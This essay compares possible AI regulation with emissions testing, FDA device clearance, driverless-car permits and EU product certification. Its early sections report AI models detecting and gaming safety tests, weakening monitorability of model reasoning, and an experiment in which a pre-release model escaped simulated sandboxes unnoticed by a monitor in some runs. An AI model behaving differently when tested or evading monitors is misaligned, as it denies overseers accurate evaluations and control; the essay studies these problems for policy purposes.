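Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that ran one way in laboratory emissions tests and another way on the road. Investigators could ask who had ordered it, the law already prohibited it, and the company could replace the code. An AI model can recognise tests without anyone writing such code, because a model that learns to read a situation closely will also pick up signs that the situation is artificial. In its published principles, Anthropic asks Claude to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested, which is the opposite of what Volkswagen's software was designed to do.

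Other companies' models can also recognise tests. Constantin (2026) reports in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* that the laboratory Neo Research found this ability in the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Chow (2026) writes in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that the ability in Chinese models rose from almost none to nearly the American level within a few months.

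A law against defeat devices would therefore catch a developer who deliberately trained a model to behave well only in tests, but would miss most of the problem. The European carbon gap is a closer comparison. If a developer can't release a model until its safety scores are good enough, it will adjust the training until they are, and some adjustments may improve behaviour only in situations that look like tests, without the developer knowing. A rule could still require developers to measure and report the difference between behaviour in tests and in real use, whatever the cause. Unlike Volkswagen, which knew its cars polluted more on the road than in tests, an AI developer would have to do research to find out whether its model behaves differently.

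### What monitoring in use can add

A road test is hard to game because the car is doing what the regulator cares about. Monitoring an AI system at work has the same advantage, since nobody has to imitate real use convincingly. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that a second AI model often reads an agent's actions and written reasoning and tries to stop the agent before it does harm. The monitor can detect mistakes and attempts at unauthorised actions, although AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many of the methods are new and that researchers do not understand their limits well. Comparing test results with records from real use also shows how far to trust the test, and Hsu and Arnesen say that OpenAI has begun to track the difference between the two.

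Exhaust gas contains the pollutant whether or not the engine's computer reports it. An AI monitor depends more on what the model writes down, and models now need to write less. Without writing out its working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about six minutes for the earlier models AISI tested. In AISI's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

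AISI also asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes, closed environments meant to contain them, while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly every escape that needed the most complicated steps. 凤凰网科技 reports that AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misconduct is hard to hide or takes long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

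The volume of records is another obstacle. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched about 141,000 test transcripts for cases in which Claude had reached real systems, but missed a relevant set. It later found a fourth incident in that set and widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Anthropic had the advantages of knowing what it was looking for and owning the records. The researcher who tested the two Volkswagens could tell what other drivers' cars were emitting, because the cars were all alike and the road was public. An outsider can pay to use an AI model but can't see what it does for other customers, so a regulator would need a legal right to sample the developer's records. The developer has no such records for a model that people run on their own computers from published weights.

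## Medical device clearance and AI without a fixed purpose

Medical devices can't all take the same test, as new cars largely do for emissions, because a thermometer and a pacemaker do different jobs. The FDA therefore starts from a device's intended purpose, meaning the use its maker declares, and EU law does the same. The declared use determines whether the FDA reviews a product at all and what the maker has to prove.

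### Three routes to market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Most Class I devices, such as bandages, go on sale without a review. Class II covers moderate risks and includes most AI software. Class III is for devices that keep people alive or could seriously harm them by failing, such as pacemakers.

Most Class II devices that need a review take a route called 510(k), after a section of the law. The maker must show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. The two must have the same intended purpose, and new technology must not raise different questions of safety. Bench tests or existing scans are often enough, so many devices reach patients without a new clinical trial. If nothing comparable exists and the risk is low or moderate, the maker can use the De Novo route, in which the FDA judges the device on its own merits and writes rules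 for its type. Later makers can use that device as the comparison in a 510(k). Class III devices generally need premarket approval, which usually requires clinical trials of the device itself.

Software changes often, but a device maker must normally apply to the FDA again before releasing an update that could significantly affect safety. In December 2022 Congress let the agency approve future updates together with the device, through a predetermined change control plan. In the plan, the maker lists the changes it expects to make, explains how it will test each one and what result counts as a pass, and assesses the risks. For instance, a company might plan to retrain software that reads scans on images from a new scanner, and to release the update only if accuracy on a separate set of images does not fall. If the company follows the plan, it does not have to apply again. The FDA expects the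 changes to stay within the device's intended purpose.

These plans partly answer Guha and colleagues' worry that a licensing agency would have to decide which model updates need a new licence. But the plans depend on the maker knowing in advance what an update will do. The maker of software that reads medical scans usually knows this, while the developer of a general-purpose model often learns what a new version can do by testing it afterwards.

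### An eye test, from claim to sale

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first AI device to give a screening result without a doctor interpreting the image. It looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. The maker claimed only that the software would detect more-than-mild retinopathy in adults with diabetes who had no earlier diagnosis of it, using photographs from one model of camera. Staff in an ordinary clinic upload the photographs, and the software recommends either a visit to an eye specialist or another test in 12 months.

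IDx-DR took the De Novo route because nothing like it was on sale. According to the FDA's announcement, the maker tested it on 900 patients at 10 primary care sites. It correctly identified 87.4% of those who had more than mild retinopathy, missing about one case in eight, and 89.5% of those who did not. The FDA could judge whether that was good enough because it knew that a miss would lead to a late referral and which patients it would affect. It could also say who should not take the test, such as pregnant women, in whom the disease can progress very fast. Competitors later cited IDx-DR as the existing device in their own 510(k) applications.

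Once a device is on sale, its maker must report to the FDA deaths and serious injuries that the device may have caused, and malfunctions that could cause them if they happened again. The FDA puts these reports in a public database. The system works better for a pacemaker that stops than for eye-screening software that misses a case, because the result reassures the patient, and if their sight fails two years later, perhaps nobody will suspect the software.

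### How well cleared AI devices work

The best evidence for AI in imaging comes from a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, which Gommers and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden. In the AI group, software scored each image for risk, and most of the low-risk ones went to a single radiologist. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other, with no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, though this difference was not statistically significant. Interim results had also shown that using AI reduced reading work by 44%. The trial tested the full screening process on real patients and ran long enough to count the cancers that screening had missed. American clinics usually have one radiologist read each mammogram, so the benefit there could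 differ.

Few devices have evidence of this quality. *Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated* (Chouffani El Fassi et al., 2024) examined 521 AI devices that the FDA had authorised and found no published clinical validation for 226 of them. Only 22 had been tested in a randomised trial. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) counted 182 recalls affecting 60 of 950 devices. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and recalls were more common among devices without reported clinical validation.

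The early recalls suggest that users found faults that a better test could have found first, although a recall can be a minor software fix and a device with no published study may still work well. The 510(k) route makes missed faults likely because a maker can prove equivalence without showing that patients do better. The FDA has also been cutting back its advice on the subject, and on 7 January 2026 it withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026).

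### Software that is not a device

In 2016 Congress took some software out of the legal definition of a device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four conditions, all of which software for medical decisions must meet to escape review. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart trace. It must work from ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, single test results and clinical guidelines. Its recommendations must go to a health professional. The professional must be able to check the reasons for them, so as not to rely mainly on the software.

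In *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation on the same guidance, Faruq and Deoras (2026) connect the last condition to automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's suggestion too much. The bias gets worse in an emergency, when there is no time to think. So software that searches a patient's records for signs of sepsis and raises an alarm still counts as a device, even though it reads no images.

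Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, software could avoid review only if it offered a doctor a list of options. Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026) reports critics' complaint that this made developers invent alternatives where medical guidelines supported one answer. In 2026, the FDA said it would not enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

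Separate guidance, the FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), covers low-risk products for a healthy lifestyle. The agency does not intend to check whether these are devices, and it adds that a product's place in this category does not show that the product is safe or effective. Small differences in function or wording can decide which side of the line a product falls on:

| The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | The FDA treats it as a device |
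|---|---|
| Estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble, for a doctor to consider | Estimates the risk for the next 24 hours |
| Drafts a report, with a suggested diagnosis, from a radiologist's findings | Analyses the scan itself |
| Tracks sleep and exercise, which may help people live well with anxiety | Claims to help treat an anxiety disorder |

### Chatbots that give medical advice

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026, the day after the FDA released the wellness guidance and the first version of the decision support guidance. The company says the product is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. McCarty (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT Health nudges AI closer to FDA regulatory divide*, observed that generative AI had largely escaped the FDA's oversight until then.

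Read literally, the FDA's decision support guidance would not exempt such a product. The exemption covers software that advises professionals, and the FDA states that software that makes recommendations to patients or their carers meets the definition of a device. The wellness guidance does not obviously exempt it either. Under it, a product's interface and functions count as well as its label, and products that offer treatment guidance are disqualified. But the agency's commissioner, Marty Makary, described the policy more loosely. In an interview quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA: Nonmedical wearable health data won’t face oversight*, he said that software that is "simply providing information" can do so without FDA regulation. A chatbot that explains what a patient's chest pain might mean provides information and also does part of what a doctor does in a diagnosis.

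Martin (2026), a student fellow at a health law centre at Harvard, argues that people will use ChatGPT Health to diagnose their symptoms whatever the disclaimer says, and that this makes it an unregulated medical device. Martin wants the FDA to act unless the product's design restricts such uses. Reason's *The FDA's Hands-Off Approach to Medical AI Is a Win* (2026) defends the agency's restraint, arguing that prevention is cheaper than treatment and that reviews would impose heavy costs on young companies. Neither argument is based on data about what happens to people who use these chatbots. Such data would be hard to collect unless the company had to report harm, as it would if the product were regulated as a device.

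The boundary gives companies a reason to avoid declaring a medical purpose. A sepsis alarm for hospital doctors needs clearance, but a general-purpose chatbot that discusses sepsis with a patient at home may not. Hyman, Phelps & McNamara's *The AI Chatbot Is In* reports that none of the more than 1,200 AI devices the FDA had authorised was for mental health. RAPS's *FDA questions on GenAI-enabled chatbots* reports that when the agency asked its advisers about a hypothetical prescription chatbot for major depression, they hesitated to recommend it for higher-risk patients without a clinician's oversight. A company might avoid having to satisfy such advisers by offering its chatbot as a friendly companion instead of declaring a therapeutic purpose.

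The FDA still says its oversight of generative AI depends on a product's intended purpose and technology, though it recognises that this is difficult. In a document on "AI therapists", it describes products with unbounded outputs, built on foundation models (its term for general-purpose models) that may not be medical devices themselves. On 18 August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on how to regulate such products and asked for comments by 19 October. According to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, the risks it lists include unclear limits to a device's intended purpose and limited insight into models that other companies supply.

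Applied Clinical Trials (2026) describes a voluntary file that a model's developer could give the FDA in confidence, which reviewers could consult whenever a device maker builds on that model. The file would not authorise the model for any use, and the device maker would still have to prove its own product safe and effective. This avoids the mistake made at Grenfell Tower, where people treated a certificate for one component as evidence about the whole wall. The proposal does not address chatbots that are not medical devices.

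### An "FDA for AI"

Some people would go further and have an agency approve the models themselves. According to Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, raised the idea of vetting new models "just like an FDA drug" in spring 2026, but the executive order that followed in June ruled out mandatory licensing.

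*Certified Safe* (2024) describes a possible design for such a system. Despite the popular label, it is modeled mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new aircraft. A new agency would oversee any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold no model had passed when the plan was published. The process has five phases, and the developer needs the agency's consent to move from one to the next.

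In the first phase, ideation, the developer reports how much computing power it plans to use, and smaller projects leave the process at this point. In the second, the developer applies for permission to train. It describes the model, its data, the safety measures and the security of the data centres, and predicts how capable the model will be at set points during training. In the third phase, training, the agency compares the model's test results with those predictions. If the model already matched the best in the world a third of the way through and was still improving fast, the agency could order a pause. During this phase, the developer and the agency also agree on a "certification basis", a list of requirements for release, and on the experiments that will test whether the model meets them.

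In the fourth phase, the developer runs those experiments and uses the results to argue that the model meets each requirement. The agency has full access to the model, so it can repeat a sample of the experiments and add secret ones. If the agency is satisfied, it issues a card that sets out where and how the developer may deploy the model, and any other deployment is illegal. The fifth phase lasts as long as the model is in use. It includes further tests, incident reports and inspections, and the agency can withdraw its approval.

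This plan is a form of product approval, but its permission to train is close to possession licensing because nobody could lawfully create a large model without it. The plan starts this early because of concerns about theft and internal use, which also led Anderljung and colleagues to suggest a development licence.

*Certified Safe* grades the obstacles as shallow, blurry or deep. Secret training is a shallow problem because it needs a huge data centre, which is hard to hide. Secret deployment is a deep problem because a company could secretly give its own engineers an unapproved variant of an approved model. The compute threshold would also become outdated as methods improve. By late 2023, a model with 7 billion weights had outperformed the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion. Other deep problems include writing the list of requirements and showing that a model meets them.

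Aircraft certification can fail even with thousands of rules that are easy to check. One FAA rule, for example, requires emergency lights to stay bright enough for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing, which anyone with a light meter and a clock can test. *Certified Safe* points to only two deaths on American commercial flights since 2010, but that count leaves out the 346 people who died when two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in Indonesia and Ethiopia. The FAA had certified the design, and *Certified Safe* itself mentions that Boeing had talked the agency out of one requirement and concealed what it knew about unsafe systems.

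### What would the regulator test?

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA's power over drugs, doubts that the FDA's approach transfers easily to AI. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as compulsory testing whose results the regulator uses to decide whether a firm may proceed. This veto makes firms test more than they otherwise would. It also encourages them to be honest, because a drug company earns most from its newest products and will soon need the regulator's approval again. AI developers would have the same incentive, since they replace their models even faster.

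Drug testing is difficult to adapt to AI because the products differ. A drug is one molecule, so regulators can combine results from all the patients who take it. With an AI model, it's unclear how much fine-tuning, or how many new tools, would make it a different product. A model that failed its review would also still be worth stealing, whereas a failed drug is harmless in storage.

Drug reviewers also know which harms to look for. They have measured liver damage for decades and can estimate its probability at a given dose. Carpenter and Ezell think AI poses some harms whose probability nobody can estimate and others that nobody has imagined. They compare adversarial testing of models to the stress tests that American regulators ran on financial institutions before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. They count the lack of large samples and well-defined risks,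 and the difficulty of enforcing the rules, among the greatest obstacles to approval regulation for AI.

A regulator could address part of this problem by testing chatbots' answers to medical questions. Millions of people ask chatbots such questions, so it could collect a large sample of answers and have doctors mark them. It could set a pass mark for questions about chest pain, as the FDA in effect did for diabetic eye disease. But that would test only one use, and the regulator would need another test for legal advice and another for tutoring. This is much the same work as regulating the products one at a time, and the existing regulators in each field are better placed to do it.

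A regulator of the model itself would have to test for something that matters in every use, most likely a dangerous ability. Just Security argues that this is feasible for hacking, because a model either exploits a flaw in a piece of software or it doesn't. Help with biological weapons is harder to score. Unlike a drug trial, a test of ability shows what a model could do if misused, but not how often anyone will misuse it or what good it does. The FDA approves some very toxic cancer drugs because it can weigh the harm against the benefit to a particular group of patients. A general-purpose model has no such group, so the regulator would have to either set a level of ability that is unacceptable whatever the benefits or restrict who may use the model.

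Medicine restricts who may use many of its products. Doctors can prescribe a drug for a purpose that the FDA never reviewed, and the system allows this partly because doctors are trained, can lose their licences and can be sued by patients. Carpenter and Ezell point out that prescribers and the courts in effect regulate how people use approved products, and that AI has only the beginnings of anything similar. Copying the FDA's review without an equivalent of the prescriber would leave AI without much of this control over use.

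Reviews after approval are weaker in practice than in principle. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do follow-up studies. An AI model might be obsolete well before such a study was due.

Despite these problems, Carpenter and Ezell don't think approval regulation for AI is impossible. The FDA began in 1906 with powers to act only after a drug was on sale. In 1937 a company sold a medicine for sore throats after checking only its flavour, appearance and smell, and the antifreeze in it killed more than 100 people. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring evidence of safety before sale. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused birth defects, it also required evidence of effectiveness. AI regulators could learn by similar steps, starting with registration and incident reports. Carpenter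 and Ezell caution that learning this way requires time and mistakes, and that the worst AI accidents might be hard to recover from.

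## Driverless cars: permits, crash records and recalls

Driverless cars are probably the AI product best suited to outcome inspection, so if it can't work for them, it is unlikely to work for a chatbot. They do one job, and a company can count the miles its cars have driven. Their failures tend to be visible because a crash causes damage and often has witnesses. Human drivers do the same job on the same streets, and police records show how often they crash.

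### Who checks the cars

No federal agency approves driving software before a company puts it on American roads. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) relies on crash reports and recalls instead. Since 2021 it has required companies to report crashes that happen while a car is driving itself or within 30 seconds afterwards. If the reports point to a defect, the company may have to recall its software, which usually means sending the cars an update.

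California also requires permission in advance. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted rules in April 2026, which it summarises in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A company must test its cars with a safety driver, then without one, before applying for a deployment permit. It must drive 50,000 test miles at each stage and submit a safety case, a structured argument that the hardware, software and operations are safe. It must also declare where and in what conditions the cars will drive, and the DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires it to certify that they can't drive themselves anywhere else. This declaration works like a medical device's intended purpose, and a company that wants to change it must update the safety case and drive another 25,000 test miles. The California Public Utilities Commission decides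 whether the company may charge fares.

The permits resemble licences because a company has to qualify for one and can lose it. But they cover driving on public roads, and California does not restrict who may possess the software. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), 36 companies held a permit to test with a driver, six had received one to test without a driver, and three had ever received one to deploy without a driver.

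Until 2026 the DMV could punish a company only by suspending or revoking its permit. In August 2023, cars run by Cruise, a General Motors company, blocked emergency crews and froze at junctions, and one collided with a fire engine. The DMV did not want to shut the service down, so it got Cruise to agree to halve its fleet. That October, another driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged the victim 20 feet. The DMV revoked the permit after claims that Cruise had shown the video of the crash but paused it before the dragging. Cruise never regained its driverless permit, and General Motors later stopped funding the company. The 2026 rules let the DMV restrict a permit instead of suspending or revoking it, for instance by limiting the number of cars, the roads they use or the weather they drive in.

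Crash reports also miss some failures. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, cars run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Emergency dispatchers rang the company 31 times to get cars moved and once waited on hold for 53 minutes. A stalled car may delay an ambulance without causing a crash. According to the California State Assembly paper, the DMV had known about such stoppages only from social media and the news. Companies must now report these stoppages and their cars' total mileage.

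### Waymo's record on city streets

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes that injured someone than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. Its figures imply about 180 such crashes instead of about 1,020. For crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, the figures imply about three instead of 58.

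Waymo's researchers built the human baseline from police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the areas where its cars operate. They counted only passenger vehicles and left out freeways. They gave more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, because crash rates vary widely by location. Finally, they raised the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without this correction, the reduction would still be about 74%. The researchers could not adjust for the time of day, although crashes are more common late at night.

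The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, tested the claim with a different method. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the written accounts of 736 crashes that companies had reported to NHTSA from 2021 to 2024. For each, they judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had not carried expensive sensors and a well-known brand. They found that 22% of the crashes met or might have met this standard. Waymo's cars had 64 of these crashes while operating without a human driver, over about 50 million miles. That rate was 68% lower than the rate for human drivers on comparable roads, and Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. The overall reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had driven very few miles, its crash rate was slightly higher than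 that of human drivers.

About half of the Waymo cars in these 64 crashes were empty, which Teoh and colleagues regard as one reason for the low injury rate. It can't be the whole reason, because in Waymo's own analysis, crashes in which an airbag opened also fell by 82%, and airbags open whether or not anyone is in the car. The human average also includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, as the researchers point out, so a car can beat it and still drive worse than a careful person.

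The institute's study still relies on Waymo for mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage by comparing the mix of crash types, since a type of crash that a driving system is especially good at avoiding will make up a smaller share of its crashes. The results point in the same direction as Waymo's, but the method can't show how often the cars crash.

### The freeway ban of November 2026

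These rates all exclude freeways, so they are of little use in assessing the problem that led California to act in November 2026. CBT News reported that Waymo cars entered closed freeway work zones in Phoenix nine times in April, and that seven cars did so in the San Francisco Bay Area on one day in May. Waymo paused its freeway rides, recalled the software in 3,871 cars in June, and resumed the rides later that year.

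The repair did not solve the problem. According to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), Waymo's recall documents list eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November. In *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the motoring journalist Brian Potter describes the two cases that the DMV singled out. On 5 November three cars drove into a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, in an incident captured on a widely shared video, a car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down.

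On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". The order became public on 17 November. Waymo then also paused freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority. Its service on city streets continued.

Two days later Waymo filed two recalls with NHTSA, and each appears to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. One concerned closed freeway lanes. At the end of November Waymo was still working on a repair and keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime. The other concerned hand signals at junctions. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Waymo car had followed a police officer's directions and then crashed after something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished updating the software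 to address this on 6 November, before filing the recall.

Waymo says nobody was hurt in the freeway incidents and no cars collided, so the DMV acted on near misses. It could also ban the cars from one type of road without stopping the rest of the service, which the old rules would not have allowed. This is a good result for outcome inspection. The repairs are less reassuring, because the company designs them and the regulator may learn whether they worked only from later incidents. In November NHTSA opened an inquiry into an earlier update that was meant to make Waymo's cars wait for school buses stopped with their red lights on. According to Claims Journal, most of the school bus incidents came after Waymo had declared the repair complete.

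Waymo could take all its cars off the freeways at once because it runs the whole fleet, but the developer of an open-weight model could not withdraw the model in the same way.

### How many miles would show that a car rarely kills?

Waymo has enough injury crashes to compare with the human rate, but deaths are much rarer. Suppose that each trial of a system fails with probability *p* and that the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is then

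(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is large, a long run without failures is unlikely. To find the highest *p* that is still plausible at the usual 95% confidence, set this chance equal to 5% and take logarithms:

*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. If *p* were any higher, the chance of seeing at least one failure would have been more than 95%. A system that passes 1,000 trials without failing could still fail about three times in every 1,000.

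Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied this to driverless cars in 2016. They treated each mile as a trial and used a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles that the cars would have to drive without a death, which would take 100 cars more than 12 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a higher US rate of 1.34 for 2022, which reduces the requirement to about 224 million miles. A company would need twice as many miles to show that its cars kill at no more than half the human rate. For catastrophes, the tolerable probability is far lower, so the number of trials needed soon becomes impossible to run.

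Waymo's 271.3 million miles are close to the RAND figure, but that figure applies only if there have been no deaths. With no deaths, the upper limit on Waymo's death rate would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, just below the national rate for 2022. A single death would raise the limit to about 1.75, above the national rate. Driverless-car companies together reported two deaths to NHTSA between 2021 and June 2026, according to the California State Assembly paper.

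The national rate is also a poor baseline, because it includes country roads and freeways. In the data Teoh and colleagues collected for city streets, human drivers were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, or about six over Waymo's distance. If Waymo's cars had been in two, that would be encouraging but not conclusive, because a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would be in two or fewer about 6% of the time.

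Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths. It expects to do well because its cars don't speed, drink or get distracted, and because they avoided most of the fatal crashes that its researchers reconstructed in simulation. That prediction is reasonable but not yet confirmed on the road. The difference in injury crashes, about 180 compared with 1,020, is far too large to be due to chance.

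The calculation also assumes that *p* stays the same. Waymo combines miles from every version of its software, so a new version is judged mostly on the record of older ones. Counting each version separately would avoid this, but would leave too few miles to conclude much about any of them. AI developers who replace their models every few months would have the same problem.

### What a general-purpose model lacks

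A regulator who wanted a similar record for a general-purpose model would first need something to count. Developers can count users or conversations, but a million conversations about recipes may carry less risk than one session in which an AI agent can change the settings of a power station. The risk per mile driven also varies. In Waymo's data, human drivers have more than three times as many injury crashes per mile in San Francisco as in Phoenix. Researchers can correct for that because they have crash and traffic statistics for each place, but nobody has comparable statistics for conversations with an AI model.

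The regulator would also need to know how well people do the same work. Police have long recorded crashes, but nobody keeps a similar record of how often lawyers cite the wrong case or tutors teach something false. Researchers can measure human performance for one use at a time, as they did in the Swedish mammography trial. For a general-purpose model, the regulator would need a separate baseline for each use. Some uses, such as searching hundreds of millions of documents in a week, have no human equivalent.

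Inspecting by outcome also depends on someone reporting the harm. A driverless car that hits something usually leaves evidence, and the company must tell NHTSA. A patient whom a chatbot wrongly reassures may never suspect the error, as with the eye-screening software, so the developer may never hear of it. Even for cars the federal records are incomplete, because NHTSA requires companies to report crashes but not miles driven. Teoh and colleagues could calculate crash rates only for Waymo, which publishes its mileage voluntarily, and they want the government to require such reports. To calculate incident rates, an AI regulator would need a similar rule requiring reports of usage by type of task.

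## The EU AI Act: product certification meets general-purpose models

Most goods have no records like those on Waymo's crashes and mileage. Governments rely on makers and private laboratories to check these goods before sale, and officials intervene mainly when something goes wrong. The EU built its AI Act on this system of product certification. Late in the negotiations, legislators added separate rules for general-purpose models, which have no declared use to certify.

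### Underwriters Laboratories and the CE mark

Before the Chicago World's Fair of 1893, fire insurers worried about the electric lighting and sent an engineer, William Henry Merrill, to inspect it. The next year, Merrill used insurers' money to found what became Underwriters Laboratories (UL). A company that wants the UL mark on a toaster sends in samples, which UL's engineers test against a published standard. If the samples pass, the company may print the mark, and UL inspectors visit the factory without notice to check that it still makes the same toaster. No general federal law requires the mark on household appliances, but many shops insist on one. The insurers wanted honest tests because they paid for the fires, whereas today the tests are paid for by manufacturers, who can switch to a competing laboratory.

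In the EU, the letters CE on a toy or a drill are the maker's declaration that the product meets EU law. The law sets broad requirements, for example that a toy must not endanger children's health. European standards organisations, whose committee members come largely from industry, turn these into standards with specific tests and limits. If a maker follows the standards, the authorities must presume that the product complies until someone shows otherwise. The maker carries out a conformity assessment to show that the product meets the legal requirements, then signs a declaration and applies the mark.

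For most products, the maker does the whole assessment. Riskier ones, such as pacemakers, also need assessment by a notified body, a testing or auditing organisation that a national government has approved for the work. It is often a private company, and the maker chooses and pays it.

### The PIP breast implants

From 2001 the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled most of its breast implants with a cheap industrial silicone not approved for medical use. The implants carried the CE mark. PIP's notified body, the German company TÜV Rheinland, had approved PIP's quality system and a design file that described a medical-grade gel. TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, each time with advance notice. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later told police that staff hid the industrial silicone before the auditors came. TÜV Rheinland did not test the implants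 or check the purchase records, which might have shown that PIP was buying too little of the approved gel.

French government inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, after reports of unusually many ruptures. By then about 300,000 women, possibly more, had received the implants. A British expert review found that they were two to six times as likely to rupture as other brands, but found no evidence that the gel was toxic. Mas went to prison. A German patient sued TÜV Rheinland, and in 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a notified body had to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records only if it had evidence that a device might not comply.

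At Grenfell Tower, the makers misled people about products they actually sold, but PIP's file described a gel that most of its implants did not contain, so reading the file would not have revealed the danger. EU law now requires notified bodies to make surprise visits to makers of higher-risk devices at least once every five years and to test samples. Such a substitution would be easier with AI software that runs on the maker's own computers, because the maker can replace the model overnight without buying different materials. An auditor would have to check that the model in the file is the one customers are using.

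### What the AI Act took from product law

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) states in its preamble that its rules for high-risk AI should be consistent with the EU's general framework for products. These rules supplement existing law on product safety, employment and data protection. The European Commission, which proposes and helps enforce EU law, drafted the Act in 2021, when most commercial AI systems were each built for a single task.

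The Act bans a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour and reading employees' emotions at work. It classes two other groups of uses as high-risk. The first is AI in products that already need an outside assessment, such as many medical devices. The second is a list of stand-alone uses, which according to the National Law Review includes employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Most other uses carry few or no duties.

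As with medical devices, the rules that apply to a system depend on the purpose its maker intends for it. The high-risk rules cover software sold to sort job applicants, but not similar software that sorts holiday photographs. The maker of a high-risk system must manage risks, check its data, keep records, allow for human oversight and reach a suitable level of accuracy before applying the CE mark.

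Few of these systems will undergo an outside audit. According to the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, biometric systems are the only stand-alone uses that can currently require a notified body, or outside auditor. The makers of all the others do their own assessments. If a company lied about its hiring software, no outside auditor would check its claims, and the lie would probably come out only if an authority investigated.

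### A hiring tool built on someone else's model

Suppose a small company sells software that reads job applications and ranks the candidates. It pays a large AI developer for access to a general-purpose model and writes the instructions that tell the model what to look for. In the Act's terms, the small company is the provider of a high-risk system and the large one is the provider of a general-purpose model. Once all the rules apply, they will owe the following:

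| | Maker of the hiring tool | Provider of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | A technical file, and instructions for employers | A technical description for regulators, and another for companies that build on the model |
| Data | Relevant data, with checks for bias | A public summary of the training data, and a policy on copyright |
| Testing | Accuracy, robustness and security in ranking applicants | Tests for large-scale dangers, but only if the model counts as a systemic risk |
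| Before sale | Self-assessment, declaration, CE mark and an entry in an EU database | Notice to the Commission if training compute passes a threshold |
| After sale | Monitoring, and reports of serious incidents | Reports of serious incidents, again only for systemic-risk models |

The employer has duties too, including putting a competent person in charge of oversight and telling candidates about the tool.

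The maker can test its tool because the tool has a specific task. The maker can have recruiters rank a few thousand old applications and compare their rankings with the tool's. It can also replace only the name on an application and see whether the score changes. The model's provider could run the same tests, but it does not know what instructions the maker will write.

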